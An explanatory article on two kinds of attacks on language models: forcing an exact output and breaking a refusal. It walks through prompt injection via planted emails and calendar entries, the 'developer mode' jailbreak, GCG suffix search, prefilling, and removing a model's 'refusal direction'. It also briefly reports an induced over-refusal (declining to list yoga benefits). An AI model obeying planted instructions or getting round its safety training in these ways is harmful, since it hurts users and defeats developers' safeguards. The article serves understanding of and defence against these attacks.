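# Forcing an exact output and breaking a refusal: two different attacks on language models

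## How a prompt can attack a model, and how text becomes action

An adversarial prompt is text meant to make a language model produce output that its developer or user does not want. Attackers write these prompts by hand or find them by computer search, and they have two different goals. Refusal-breaking, commonly called jailbreaking, gets a model to carry out a request that its developer trained it to refuse, such as helping with a crime, and any wording of the answer will do. Output forcing gets a model to produce an exact string that the attacker chose beforehand, such as a command, a web address or the recipient of an email, and a near miss usually fails.

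Both attacks exploit the way a model turns a prompt into text. Forcing an exact string seldom gains an attacker much if a person only reads the output. But software now acts on what models write, and a string in the right place can make it move money or send a file.

### Tokens and decoding

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, where "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Decoding is the step that picks one of these tokens. The software appends it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next token.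 After "all" is added, for example, "the" has a probability of 0.77. These steps repeat until the answer is complete, and each pick changes the probabilities for the tokens after it.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same input gives the same output each time. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "all" would come up about 44 times in a hundred and "that" about eight times. Most systems sample, often with a setting called temperature that makes the probabilities more or less even. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. At 10, the four words are almost equally likely.

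The decoding method matters a good deal to an attacker who needs an exact string. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the probability of "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Suppose an attacker has raised the probability of every token in a twenty-token target to 0.9. Greedy decoding then produces the target every time, but sampling at a temperature of 1 produces it about one time in eight, because 0.9²⁰ is roughly 0.12. An attacker who only wants the gist of a forbidden answer hardly faces this problem, since a synonym here or there doesn't matter.

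Researchers usually work with the negative logarithm of the product, which can be written as a sum and gets smaller as the string becomes more likely. Developers minimise the same quantity when they adjust a model to predict given text. An attacker can leave the model unchanged and minimise it by adjusting the prompt.

### Refusal training

Jurafsky and Martin divide training into three stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Instruction tuning then trains it on example requests paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, trainers supply two responses to the same request, mark one as accepted and the other as rejected, and adjust the model to make the accepted one more likely. In the textbook's example, a person asks how to embezzle money. The accepted response calls it a felony and declines, while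 the rejected one begins by suggesting fake expense reports. Developers have since added to these methods. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone can download, attributes their refusals to deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a further change, introduced with GPT-5, in which the training reward penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity. This lets the model give a partial, harmless answer where older models refused outright.

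Training and prompts both shift the probabilities of a model's answers. Training makes a forbidden answer unlikely after the requests the trainers anticipated and similar ones, but it does not delete the answer, and a different prompt may make it likely again. Developers therefore add other layers of protection, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for abuse. OpenAI reports that its 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model still fails to refuse about one request in twelve.

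### One sequence of tokens

Before every reply, software joins the whole conversation into a single sequence of tokens and passes it to the model. The sequence begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is normally hidden from users. The rest consists of the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and anything the software has fetched, such as web pages or emails. A chat template puts special markers around each part to show its role. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that only these markers distinguish the parts. The architecture has no separate channel for instructions, and the model processes a stranger's email through the same computations as the developer's instructions.

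The markers differ between model families, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents, but the principle is the same. *Tool Calling*, a documentation page from the French AI company Mistral, shows a complete exchange about the sum 2+2 as one unbroken string, which contains the list of available tools, the question, the model's request to a calculator, the calculator's result and the final answer.

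Outsiders are not supposed to be able to type a role marker. Mistral, for example, reserves special tokens for its markers, which ordinary text should never produce. Developers also train models to rank the roles. In the gpt-oss models, the system message outranks the developer's message, which outranks the user's, and tool output comes last. But this ranking is a learned tendency, as refusals are, and no program enforces it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, which role a piece of text registered as. Text written in the style of a user's request registered as one even inside the markers for tool output. If style outweighs the marker, an attacker can imitate a user's style instead of forging a marker.

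### From text to action

A language model can send an email only by writing text that other software treats as an order to send it. A model connected to such software is called an agent. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, breaks the process into five steps. Suppose, for example, that Maria asks her assistant to let Bob know that Thursday's meeting has moved to 3 pm.

The assistant's software first sends the model her request together with a list of tools. One of them is "send_email", which takes two pieces of text, "to" and "body". The model then generates, token by token as always, a structured call:

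```
{"name": "send_email", "arguments": {"to": "bob@example.com", "body": "The meeting on Thursday is now at 3 pm."}}
```

A parser, a program that takes text apart by fixed rules, reads this call and passes the two values to a mail function, which sends the email. The application, not the model, runs the parser and the mail function. In the fourth step, the software adds the result, perhaps just the word "sent", to the sequence and runs the model again. The model then generates a final reply to Maria or, if the task needs more work, another call. Agents repeat this loop of reasoning, acting and reading the result until they finish the task.

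The call is in JSON, a common format for structured data, and a fair amount of it can vary. Spaces and line breaks between the parts make no difference. "Body" may come before "to", because the software looks up each value by its name. Bob will understand the message in many wordings, and nearly all mail systems ignore capital letters in an address. So this version does the same job:

```
{ "name": "send_email",
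  "arguments": { "body": "Thursday's meeting has moved to 3 pm.",
                 "to": "Bob@example.com" } }
```

Other characters must be exact. If the model leaves out a quotation mark, the parser rejects the call. If it writes "email_send", the software finds no such tool. If it writes "rob" instead of "bob", the call is still valid, and the software sends the email to somebody else or to an address that does not exist.

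The email address is an exact argument, a part of a tool call that must be correct to the character. Account numbers and URLs are also exact arguments. Software can catch or even prevent formatting mistakes. OpenAI's strict mode makes a call follow the structure the programmer declared, and the programmer can also limit a field to a short list of values, such as Celsius and Fahrenheit. A field for email addresses usually has no such list, so strict mode would accept Rob's address, or an attacker's, in place of Bob's.

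### What attackers can see, and where they put their text

Attackers differ in how much of a model they can inspect. White-box access means having the model's weights, the numbers set during training. An attacker with the weights can compute the probability of any output, along with gradients, which indicate how changes to the prompt would raise or lower that probability. Anyone who downloads an open model such as Qwen or Gemma has this access. Black-box access means being able only to send inputs and see outputs, as is usually the case with a commercial model that runs on its owner's servers. Hofer and colleagues separately distinguish attackers by how much they know about the situation. An attacker who knows the user's exact task can tailor the text to it. Otherwise, the text has to work across many tasks. A stranger who sends an attack to someone's assistant often doesn't have the weights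 or know the task.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types text into the model's input to try to override the developer's instructions. OpenAI tested this on the gpt-oss models. In the system message, the model was instructed to withhold the phrase "access granted" unless a secret condition held, and the user tried to extract it. According to the OpenAI model card, the larger gpt-oss model scored 78%, the smaller one 64%, and o4-mini, an OpenAI model available only as a service, 92%. On the company's jailbreak tests, all three scored between 96% and 99%. The gpt-oss models were about as good as o4-mini at refusing but clearly worse at guarding a phrase, which suggests that a model can be good at one without being equally good at the other. The scores don't show that phrases are easier to extract than forbidden content, because the two sets do not share a scale and the jailbreak tests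 used known tricks.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the model will read while working for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave an early description of this attack. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues observed that once an application fetches web pages or emails, anyone who can write one can put instructions in front of the model. They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, and compared processing untrusted text to running untrusted code.

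They also listed ways to deliver the text. An attacker can publish it on a page and push the page up the search rankings, mail it to an inbox that an assistant reads, hide it in a code library, or trick users into pasting it in. One of their tests used Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4 assistant, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Instructions on the page affected the model's answers even when the user couldn't see them. Models have since become harder to fool. OpenAI, for example, describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

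Attackers can plant text in the same place for different purposes. One might want the model to produce a single address, but Greshake and colleagues also described attackers who would be satisfied with a slanted summary of a document, in any wording.

### Two cases

A man asks a chatbot how to embezzle from his employer, and it declines. He says he needs the scheme for a novel, then tells the chatbot to imagine that it is in an unrestricted "developer mode", a trick that spread among users soon after ChatGPT's release. Eventually the chatbot explains how to pad an expense report, though hundreds of differently worded answers would have suited him just as well.

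A woman asks her assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message, from a stranger, contains instructions to forward an invoice to an address the stranger controls. The assistant then calls "send_email" with that address. Hofer and colleagues produced something close to this in a simulated office. Their user asked who else was coming to a networking event, and the calendar entry for the event contained planted text. The agent, running on the small open model Qwen3-4B, emailed a message to an address the attacker had picked.

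The stranger needs the model to produce one exact address, and a single wrong letter ruins the attack. This seems like the harder job, but the stranger could write the address into the email, so the model only had to copy it.

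## Two goals: one exact string, or any forbidden answer

Most of the differences between the would-be embezzler's attack and the invoice thief's come from what each attacker counts as success, so this section defines success exactly for each.

The target string t is the exact sequence of tokens the attacker wants the model to produce. Output forcing succeeds if the model's output equals t or, in a looser version, contains t. For refusal-breaking, let H be the set of all outputs that carry out a request the developer trained the model to refuse. The attack succeeds if the output is in H, which is very large. For the embezzlement request, H includes every workable scheme, in every wording and every language the model can write.

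*SoK*, a survey of prompt injection (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), gives a formula that fits both goals. The attacker looks for a text x that maximises the probability that JUDGE(R, O) is true, where R is the model's response, O is the attacker's objective, and JUDGE is any procedure that returns true or false. For output forcing, JUDGE can be a line of code that compares two strings. For refusal-breaking, JUDGE has to interpret the response to determine whether it does what the attacker asked.

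*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench, a benchmark for testing the paper's attacks, with one part for each goal. The first part has 500 "harmful strings", such as threats, profanity and misinformation, which are 3 to 44 tokens long and average 16. An attack succeeds only if the model outputs the exact string. The second part has 500 "harmful behaviors", which are instructions on the same themes. An attack succeeds if the model makes any reasonable attempt to comply, and the attacker would ideally find one text that works for many instructions. Zou and colleagues warned that deciding what is reasonable may take human judgement, because models differ in how well they can, for example, explain how to build an explosive.

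### Checking a string and judging harm

Studies differ in how strictly they score a match to an exact string. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, attacked LLaVA, a model that reads pictures as well as text, with altered images in place of written prompts. One of their attacks was meant to make the model send users to a website the attacker controlled. They ignored stray spaces at either end of the output but required every other character to match, since a garbled web address wouldn't take users to the site. Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, sampled 50 outputs for each attack and measured how much of the target appeared in them on average. This score shows whether an attack is getting closer to its target, but it would be high even for a web address that is 90% correct, which a phisher couldn't use.

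Searching for the string anywhere in the output can also mislead. A model may print an account number while warning its user about a suspicious request to pay that account, without paying anyone. Tests of agents therefore often check what the output caused. Hofer and colleagues used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which a program checks the mailbox or bank account afterwards to see whether the email was sent or the money was transferred.

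Harm is much harder to check. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers have had to use proxies. Early studies searched the output for stock refusal phrases and counted any output without them as a successful attack. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that this method counts harmless answers that happen not to refuse and can miss harmful ones that open with a disclaimer. Most researchers now ask another language model to judge. Rando and colleagues call this circular, because the second model has no formal definition of harm either. If a developer also screens outputs with a filter that resembles the judge, the defence may score almost perfectly while letting through everything the judge overlooks. People can't always judge harm either, since someone who isn't an expert can't easily tell whether a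 set of bomb instructions would work.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated judges on responses that people had already labelled. The judges define success differently. JailbreakRadar counts indirect, incomplete or fictionalised help as success, while StrongReject gives refusals zero and rates other answers by how convincing and specific they are. The most accurate judge, JADES, breaks a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one set of 400 responses. JailbreakBench, which uses one overall verdict from a model, did worse. On a set of 330 responses that contained no outright refusals, about a third of the answers it marked as successful were failures according to the human labels. A study that used JailbreakBench could therefore report a much stronger attack than one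 that used JADES on the same outputs.

The ranking warrants some caution because each of the two test sets came from a team that had also designed one of the judges. However, JADES did best on both, including the one its designers didn't help create. The human labels are also imperfect. Three people labelled each of the 400 responses, and their agreement was 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is good but leaves room for honest disagreement.

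The judge also needs the attacker's original request, because many jailbreaks disguise it as a story or a piece of code. *SoK* reports that when HarmBench, a widely used classifier, was given the original request instead of the disguised one, the share of the same saved outputs it labeled harmful changed by 71 to 87 percentage points.

Some researchers think Rando and colleagues overstate the problem's difficulty. They argue that a model should never give out instructions for explosives, whatever the context, so a developer only has to rule out certain outputs. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that a patient user can split a harmful request into questions that each look innocent. This seems right for borderline cases of H. But many cases are clear, because otherwise the better judges could not agree with people nine times out of ten.

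### Measuring how unlikely success is

The two goals can still share a scale. If a model has probability P of producing a successful output, the surprisal of success is −log₂ P, measured in bits. A probability of one half is 1 bit, a quarter is 2 bits, and every further halving adds another. For a target string, P is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the textbook phrase "all the", at 0.34, comes to about 1.6 bits. For refusal-breaking, P is the total probability of every output in H:

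P(H | prompt) = sum of P(y | prompt) over all outputs y in H

Zou and colleagues search for adversarial prompts by minimising the token-forcing loss, which is the surprisal of a target string computed with natural logarithms instead of base 2. Multiplying the loss by 1.44 converts it to bits.

Suppose an attacker chooses a target of 16 tokens, the average length in AdvBench, by picking each token at random from a vocabulary of 32,000. A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vᵗ different strings of t tokens, and specifying each token takes log₂ V bits. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) uses the same kind of counting. Here each token takes just under 15 bits, so the whole target takes about 239. If the prompt gives no hint of the target, a model's average chance of producing it is at most about one in 10⁷², because the probabilities of all the possible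 strings cannot add up to more than one.

Suppose a model complies with a forbidden request once in every 1,000 tries. The surprisal of H is then log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. At 10 bits, an attacker can repeat the request until the model complies, but at 239 bits this would take far too many tries.

A random string is an extreme case. AdvBench's strings are mostly ordinary English, which models predict far better than random text. If a model gave each token a one-in-sixteen chance, a 16-token sentence would have a 1 in 2^64 chance, or 64 bits. That is much less than the random string's 239 bits, but the sentence would still be too unlikely to get by sampling repeatedly.

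The 10 bits, on the other hand, are plausible. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that a judge marks a model's output as harmful, given the request. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to only 1.6% of the requests with greedy decoding, but to 74% of them at least once within 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A harmful answer that turns up about once in 10,000 samples has a surprisal of about 13 bits, so for many of these requests H was within about 13 bits before any attack. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, and each factor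 of ten changes the surprisal by 3.3 bits.

These numbers depend on the judge, especially when harmful answers are rare. If the true rate is one in 1,000 and the judge wrongly passes one failure in a hundred, the measured rate will be about one in 90, so 10 bits will look like 6.5. Mu's best judge wrongly passed 4% to 6% of failures, although the test sets included many borderline answers. Plain refusals are easier to judge, and *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that language models used as judges recognise them well.

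The probability of an exact string is easier to measure. Anyone who can see the model's probabilities can run it once on the prompt and target and multiply the probabilities of the target's tokens, even if the product is tiny. For H, there is no list of outputs whose probabilities could be added up. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) could efficiently compute the probability of one specific output, but had to sample repeatedly to estimate how often a model would give any correct set of instructions, and it limited its experiments because of the computation this took. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sampled from this unsafe version, and then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. Their estimates were as good as those from plain sampling, with ten to twenty times fewer samples.

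Now suppose the attacker writes the 16 random tokens into the prompt and asks the model to repeat them. If the model copies each token with a probability of 0.999, the whole string has a probability of 0.98 and a surprisal of about 0.02 bits. The same string had a surprisal of 239 bits under the earlier prompt, which gave the model no help, so a string's surprisal depends on the prompt.

The prompt doesn't have to contain a readable request. Geiping and colleagues chose a sequence of random numbers and tested whether they could make Llama-2-7b-chat reply with it. Normally the model never did. They then used a computer search to find a 256-token prompt that looks like gibberish to a person, and with that prompt the model replied with the sequence every time.

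Surprisal under an ordinary prompt therefore measures how unlikely the attacker's success is at the start, but it is a poor guide to how much work the attack will take. One sentence asking for a copy can remove 239 bits, while the 10 bits between a request and a forbidden answer may be harder to remove because the developer has trained the model not to give such answers. Rando and colleagues don't count it as a meaningful vulnerability when a user types in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The model has literally produced harmful output, but the user has learned nothing new. Copying can still help an attacker a good deal, as when the stranger gets an assistant to copy an address into an email.

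### Who attacks whom

The terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" mark a different division, and people often mix them up. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained about this in a blog post called "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing". The usual distinction is who is attacking whom. Hofer and colleagues describe the typical jailbreaker as the user, who controls what goes into the model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, likewise treats jailbreaks as attacks by a system's main user and puts indirect prompt injection in a separate category. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) similarly attributes a jailbreak, unlike a planted instruction, to someone the system has authenticated.

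A planted instruction usually harms the person the model is working for, but *Beware EviLLM* (2026) observes that it is often unclear who the victim of a jailbreak is.

Damianakis and Psounis instead define an injection as text that overrides a trusted instruction from the developer or user, and a jailbreak as an attack on the model's safety training. The two overlap, but neither contains the other. Making a customer-service bot recommend a competitor breaks only the company's rules, so it is an injection but not a jailbreak. A jailbreak typed into a model without a system prompt has no trusted instruction to override, so it is not an injection. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) presents them as successive steps, in which an injection gets the attacker's text into the model's input and a jailbreak then removes a restriction that would have blocked it.

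None of these definitions depends on how exact the output must be. Users and third parties can each pursue either goal, as these examples show:

| Attacker | Output forcing | Refusal-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| The user | A customer gets a company's agent to run a database command that the customer wrote | A man gets a chatbot to explain how to embezzle |
| A third party | A stranger's email gets an assistant to send an invoice to the stranger's address | A web page carries a hidden jailbreak, and the assistant that reads it writes abuse to its user |

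Most published work concerns the top right and bottom left cells, which probably explains why the two distinctions are easy to confuse. Attacks in the other two cells are also possible. NIST lists users who manipulate an agent's tool calls, for instance to run their own commands on the database behind it, and *The Promptware Kill Chain* notes that an injection can carry a jailbreak that takes effect when the model retrieves the injected text.

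Some attacks have neither goal. Bailey and colleagues made an image intended to make LLaVA answer questions as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. Any wording of the falsehood would do, so there was no target string, and developers don't generally train models to refuse questions about the Eiffel Tower. Greshake and colleagues described similar attacks that produce slanted summaries. An attack can also have both goals, if it forces an exact string that the model would otherwise refuse to write.

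### Hard cases

Forcing a model to produce one of AdvBench's harmful strings is an example of both attacks. If the attacker wants one particular threat, a paraphrase fails, so this is output forcing. The developer has also trained the model not to make threats, so success breaks a refusal too. When the target string t is in H, the set of forbidden outputs, the probability of t can't exceed the probability of H under the same prompt. Getting one particular forbidden sentence is therefore never easier than getting any one of them, unless the attacker changes the prompt, for instance by supplying the sentence to copy.

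An attacker who wants to steal data can't specify the whole output in advance, because they don't know what the data will be. In another attack, Bailey and colleagues tried to make LLaVA write a command that would email the user's private input to the attacker. They fixed the name of the mail function, the recipient and the subject line, and left the body open. The attack succeeded if the command matched this template and the body included the user's whole input. This still counts as output forcing, since the attacker has fixed the recipient and the form of the command, and a program can check the result.

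Geiping and colleagues also studied attacks that make a model repeat its hidden system prompt. The attacker fixes no part of the output in advance, so these attacks fall outside the definition of output forcing, even though there is only one right answer. A researcher who knows the system prompt can check for it with a program, but a real attacker might be unable to tell whether the model copied the prompt or made one up.

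In many tool calls, only one argument has to be exact. Suppose an attacker wants a banking agent to send money to a certain ten-digit account. The success set contains every valid call with that number in the right field, which may be thousands of different strings. If the digits are random and appear nowhere in the prompt, forcing them takes about 33 bits on average, however much the rest of the call can vary. This is output forcing applied to one field, so the attacker's problem is much smaller than the length of the whole call suggests.

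A goal like "delete a file" may require no exact text, because an agent could call a deletion tool, run any of several commands or overwrite the file with nothing. The goal includes an exact argument, the file's name, only if the attacker has a particular file in mind. There may also be no refusal to break, since deleting files is a routine job. Even then, a program can check for success by looking at which files remain, so output forcing shouldn't be defined as any attack whose success a program can check. Hofer and colleagues could have aimed their gradient-based attack at the literal tool call, but they found such calls long and easy to get slightly wrong. They aimed instead for a plain sentence in which the agent agrees to the task, such as "I will delete all files in the directory", and left the agent to write the call itself. This worked better in a small comparison.

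Their sentence resembles the affirmative opening, a phrase of compliance such as "Sure, here is", which attackers often use as a substitute target when they want to break a refusal. Zou and colleagues explain that they didn't target a complete forbidden answer because it would be an arbitrary choice among many, some of which the model may be more likely to give, and it would suit only one request. They targeted the opening and left the rest to the model. Their search therefore has an exact target string and uses the same loss function they use to force harmful strings. The opening is only a means of getting an answer, though, and an attack belongs with refusal-breaking if any complying answer would satisfy the attacker, whatever string the search targeted.

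Counting a compliant opening as a forbidden answer leads to bad measurements. Zou and colleagues note that a prompt could raise the chance of "sure" just by telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke. They tried to avoid this by making the target opening repeat the request. *HarmMetric Eval* similarly found that language models used as judges overrate answers that promise a step-by-step guide and then stop. Bailey and colleagues trained their jailbreak images towards compliant openings, but read the answers to their test requests by hand to see whether the model had complied.

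On this evidence, attacks differ by degree in how precise a result the attacker needs. That may be a whole message, a template with a gap, ten digits, a missing file or any answer on a forbidden topic, and there is no natural point on this scale where output forcing stops. At any level of precision, the developer may or may not have trained the model to refuse. Surprisal can't distinguish these cases, since a success set may be improbable because it is narrow or because the developer trained the model against it. The two names remain useful for attacks towards the ends of the scale, which researchers have studied most. For an attack on an agent, it is usually more informative to ask which characters must be exact and whether they are already in the prompt.

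## Breaking a refusal: why a few opening words are enough

An attacker using computer search to break a refusal would ideally look for the prompt that makes H, the set of all forbidden answers, most probable. But the attacker can only estimate this probability by sampling, which would take far too long to repeat at every step of the search. These searches therefore try to maximize the probability of a single string, which is quick to compute.

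Zou and colleagues aimed at an affirmative opening, such as "Sure, here is how to embezzle from your employer", because a complete forbidden answer would be an arbitrary target and suit only one request. The probability of an opening is the total probability of every answer that begins with it, as Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) point out in *AdvPrefix*, so the attacker does not have to pick one of those answers. The template "Sure, here is how to..." can also be completed to suit any request. Aiming at the opening helps only if a model that has written it usually goes on to comply.

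### How the opening shapes the rest

In ordinary text, "Sure, here is how to" nearly always comes before instructions, and a model that has just written those words tends to continue with instructions. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested the influence of the first words by prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue. They first tested the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply was prefilled with "I apologize, but I cannot".

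Prefilling can also break a refusal. The safety-trained version, Llama-2-7B-Chat, refuses nearly all of these requests when it writes the whole reply itself. When the reply was prefilled with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%.

The words have this effect mainly when they appear in the model's own reply. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models with encouraging text written in the style of a model's reasoning. Placing it at the end of the user's prompt raised attack success by 2.8 to 5.0 percentage points, while placing it at the start of the reply raised attack success by 34.6 to 41.4 points. For Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, a model from 2025, attack success rose from 0.6% to 96.5%.

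Anyone who runs an open model can prefill its replies, and Li and colleagues list several commercial services that offer prefilling. Attackers who can't prefill have to find a prompt that gets the model to write the opening itself.

### Searching for the prompt

The search needs a score that tells it whether one prompt is better than another. For a prompt x and a target opening with tokens t₁ to tₙ, Zou and colleagues use the token-forcing loss:

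L(x) = −[log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

Suppose the target is "Sure, here is", in four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.001, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. The first token contributes 6.9 of the total loss of about 7.3, so the attack mainly needs to make "Sure" more likely. If a better prompt raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.6 and changes nothing else, the loss falls to 0.9 and the model writes the whole opening about 41% of the time.

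Zou and colleagues' search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves the request unchanged and adds a suffix of, say, 20 tokens, which it improves one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 possible single swaps, too many to test at every step. GCG therefore uses the gradient to estimate how much each replacement token would lower the loss at each position. The estimate is rough because a gradient describes tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large one. GCG therefore uses it only to shortlist the 256 most promising tokens for each position. It then picks 512 of the shortlisted swaps at random, runs the model on each to get the exact loss, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It repeats this process from the new suffix, and after 500 steps the suffix usually looks like gibberish.

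A universal suffix works on many requests. To find one, GCG adds up the losses for several requests, each with its own version of the opening, and keeps the swap that most reduces the total. It starts with one request and adds another only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues trained a suffix on 25 requests this way and tested it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of them with Vicuna-7B, a lightly protected model, and on 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. An older method, AutoPrompt, which considers swaps at only one position per step, had a 35% success rate on Llama-2. Some of the GCG suffixes also worked on commercial models that were not used in the search.

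GCG would run the same way if the target were a web address, but an attacker who is breaking a refusal doesn't want the target string itself. He would be satisfied with "Of course. Begin with the expense reports", even though that reply doesn't match the target. If the model writes "Sure, here is how to embezzle from your employer" and stops, the search has succeeded but he has learned nothing. An attacker who uses search to break a refusal forces only a short piece of output, perhaps a dozen tokens, hoping the model will go on to write several hundred more that he never specified.

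### Safety training and the first few tokens

Surprisingly, a dozen tokens can undo safety training that covers whole replies. To find out why, Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their base versions, measuring how far the two versions' predictions differed at each token of harmful answers. The difference was large for the first few tokens and small after that, so the training had mostly changed how replies begin. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment.

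An extreme case shows why this is risky. Suppose training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leaves each later token with a probability of one, given the tokens before it. The whole answer then has a probability of zero, so the model passes any ordinary test. But anyone who supplies the first token gets the rest with certainty.

Ordinary training methods have little effect on what a model does beyond the first few words of a reply. People who write example replies don't write half a set of bomb instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, which scores a model on its own replies, a model that already opens with "I cannot" hardly ever writes the later parts of a harmful answer, so it is rarely penalised for them. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. Training changes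 a model least where it already predicts the text well, and once a refusal has begun, even a base model can predict much of the rest. Their proof assumes that the model becomes almost certain of each next token, but the probabilities they measured levelled off at around 0.5, so the theorem describes an idealised case.

Two experiments by Qi and colleagues provide causal evidence that a reply's opening words affect whether the model refuses. In the first, they retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they repeated this with a strong penalty on changing the first five tokens of a reply, the rate rose to only 4.6%. In the second, they trained the model on artificial examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. Five-token prefilling then worked 2.8% of the time instead of 42.1%. GCG's success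 rate on the same set of requests fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4%, which suggests that its suffixes do something besides producing an opening.

Work from 2026 mostly confirms the finding but gives reason to doubt that depth is the whole problem. Lyu and colleagues let Llama-2-7B-Chat get some way into a refusal and then inserted a short piece of a harmful answer. The model switched to giving harmful content more than 75% of the time. After they retrained it with Qi and colleagues' method, prefilling 25 tokens worked in only 3.8% of cases, but inserting the same number in the middle of a refusal still worked in 18.4%. This suggests that the model tends to continue whatever it is in the middle of, and that the start of the reply is just the easiest place to exploit this. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls genuinely deep alignment an open challenge, and *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes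 the safety training of current models as shallow.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to detect a bad start. The three safest open models in Li and colleagues' tests all did this. However, *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that in most of the models it tested, prefilling harmed the safety of the reasoning more than that of the final answer.

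### Refusal as a direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for refusal inside the model. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers recorded the activations just before the reply for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For each layer and each of the last few token positions, they subtracted the harmless average from the harmful average, which gave an arrow, r, pointing from "harmless" to "harmful". They kept the arrow that controlled refusal best.

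To test it, they removed the component along r from every activation x while the model ran:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x), where r̂ is r scaled to length one

All 13 open models they tried, with up to 72 billion parameters, then largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding r made models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Permanently removing r from the weights of Qwen 7B made it comply with 79.2% of a standard set of harmful requests, almost the same rate as GCG achieved by running a separate search for each request.

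Arditi and colleagues also examined how a suffix affects this direction. On harmful requests, the activations of a small Qwen model pointed strongly along r, and adding a random suffix made no difference. An adversarial suffix reduced the activation along r to about the level of a harmless request. The parts of the model that contribute most to r had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This was one suffix on one model, but *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) found much the same with 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B. The suffixes act mainly on the chat-template markers between the prompt and the reply. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked information flowing from the suffix to these markers, the attacks consistently failed.

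They failed in most cases even when the reply already began with an affirmative opening. With that opening in place, GCG suffixes succeeded more often than a meaningless suffix. The search had targeted only the opening, yet it found suffixes that weaken refusal more generally. This may explain why the suffixes worked on requests they weren't trained on. Ben-Tov and colleagues had trained each suffix on one request, but most worked on more than 2% of 741 others, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. The suffixes that worked on the most requests also influenced the markers most strongly.

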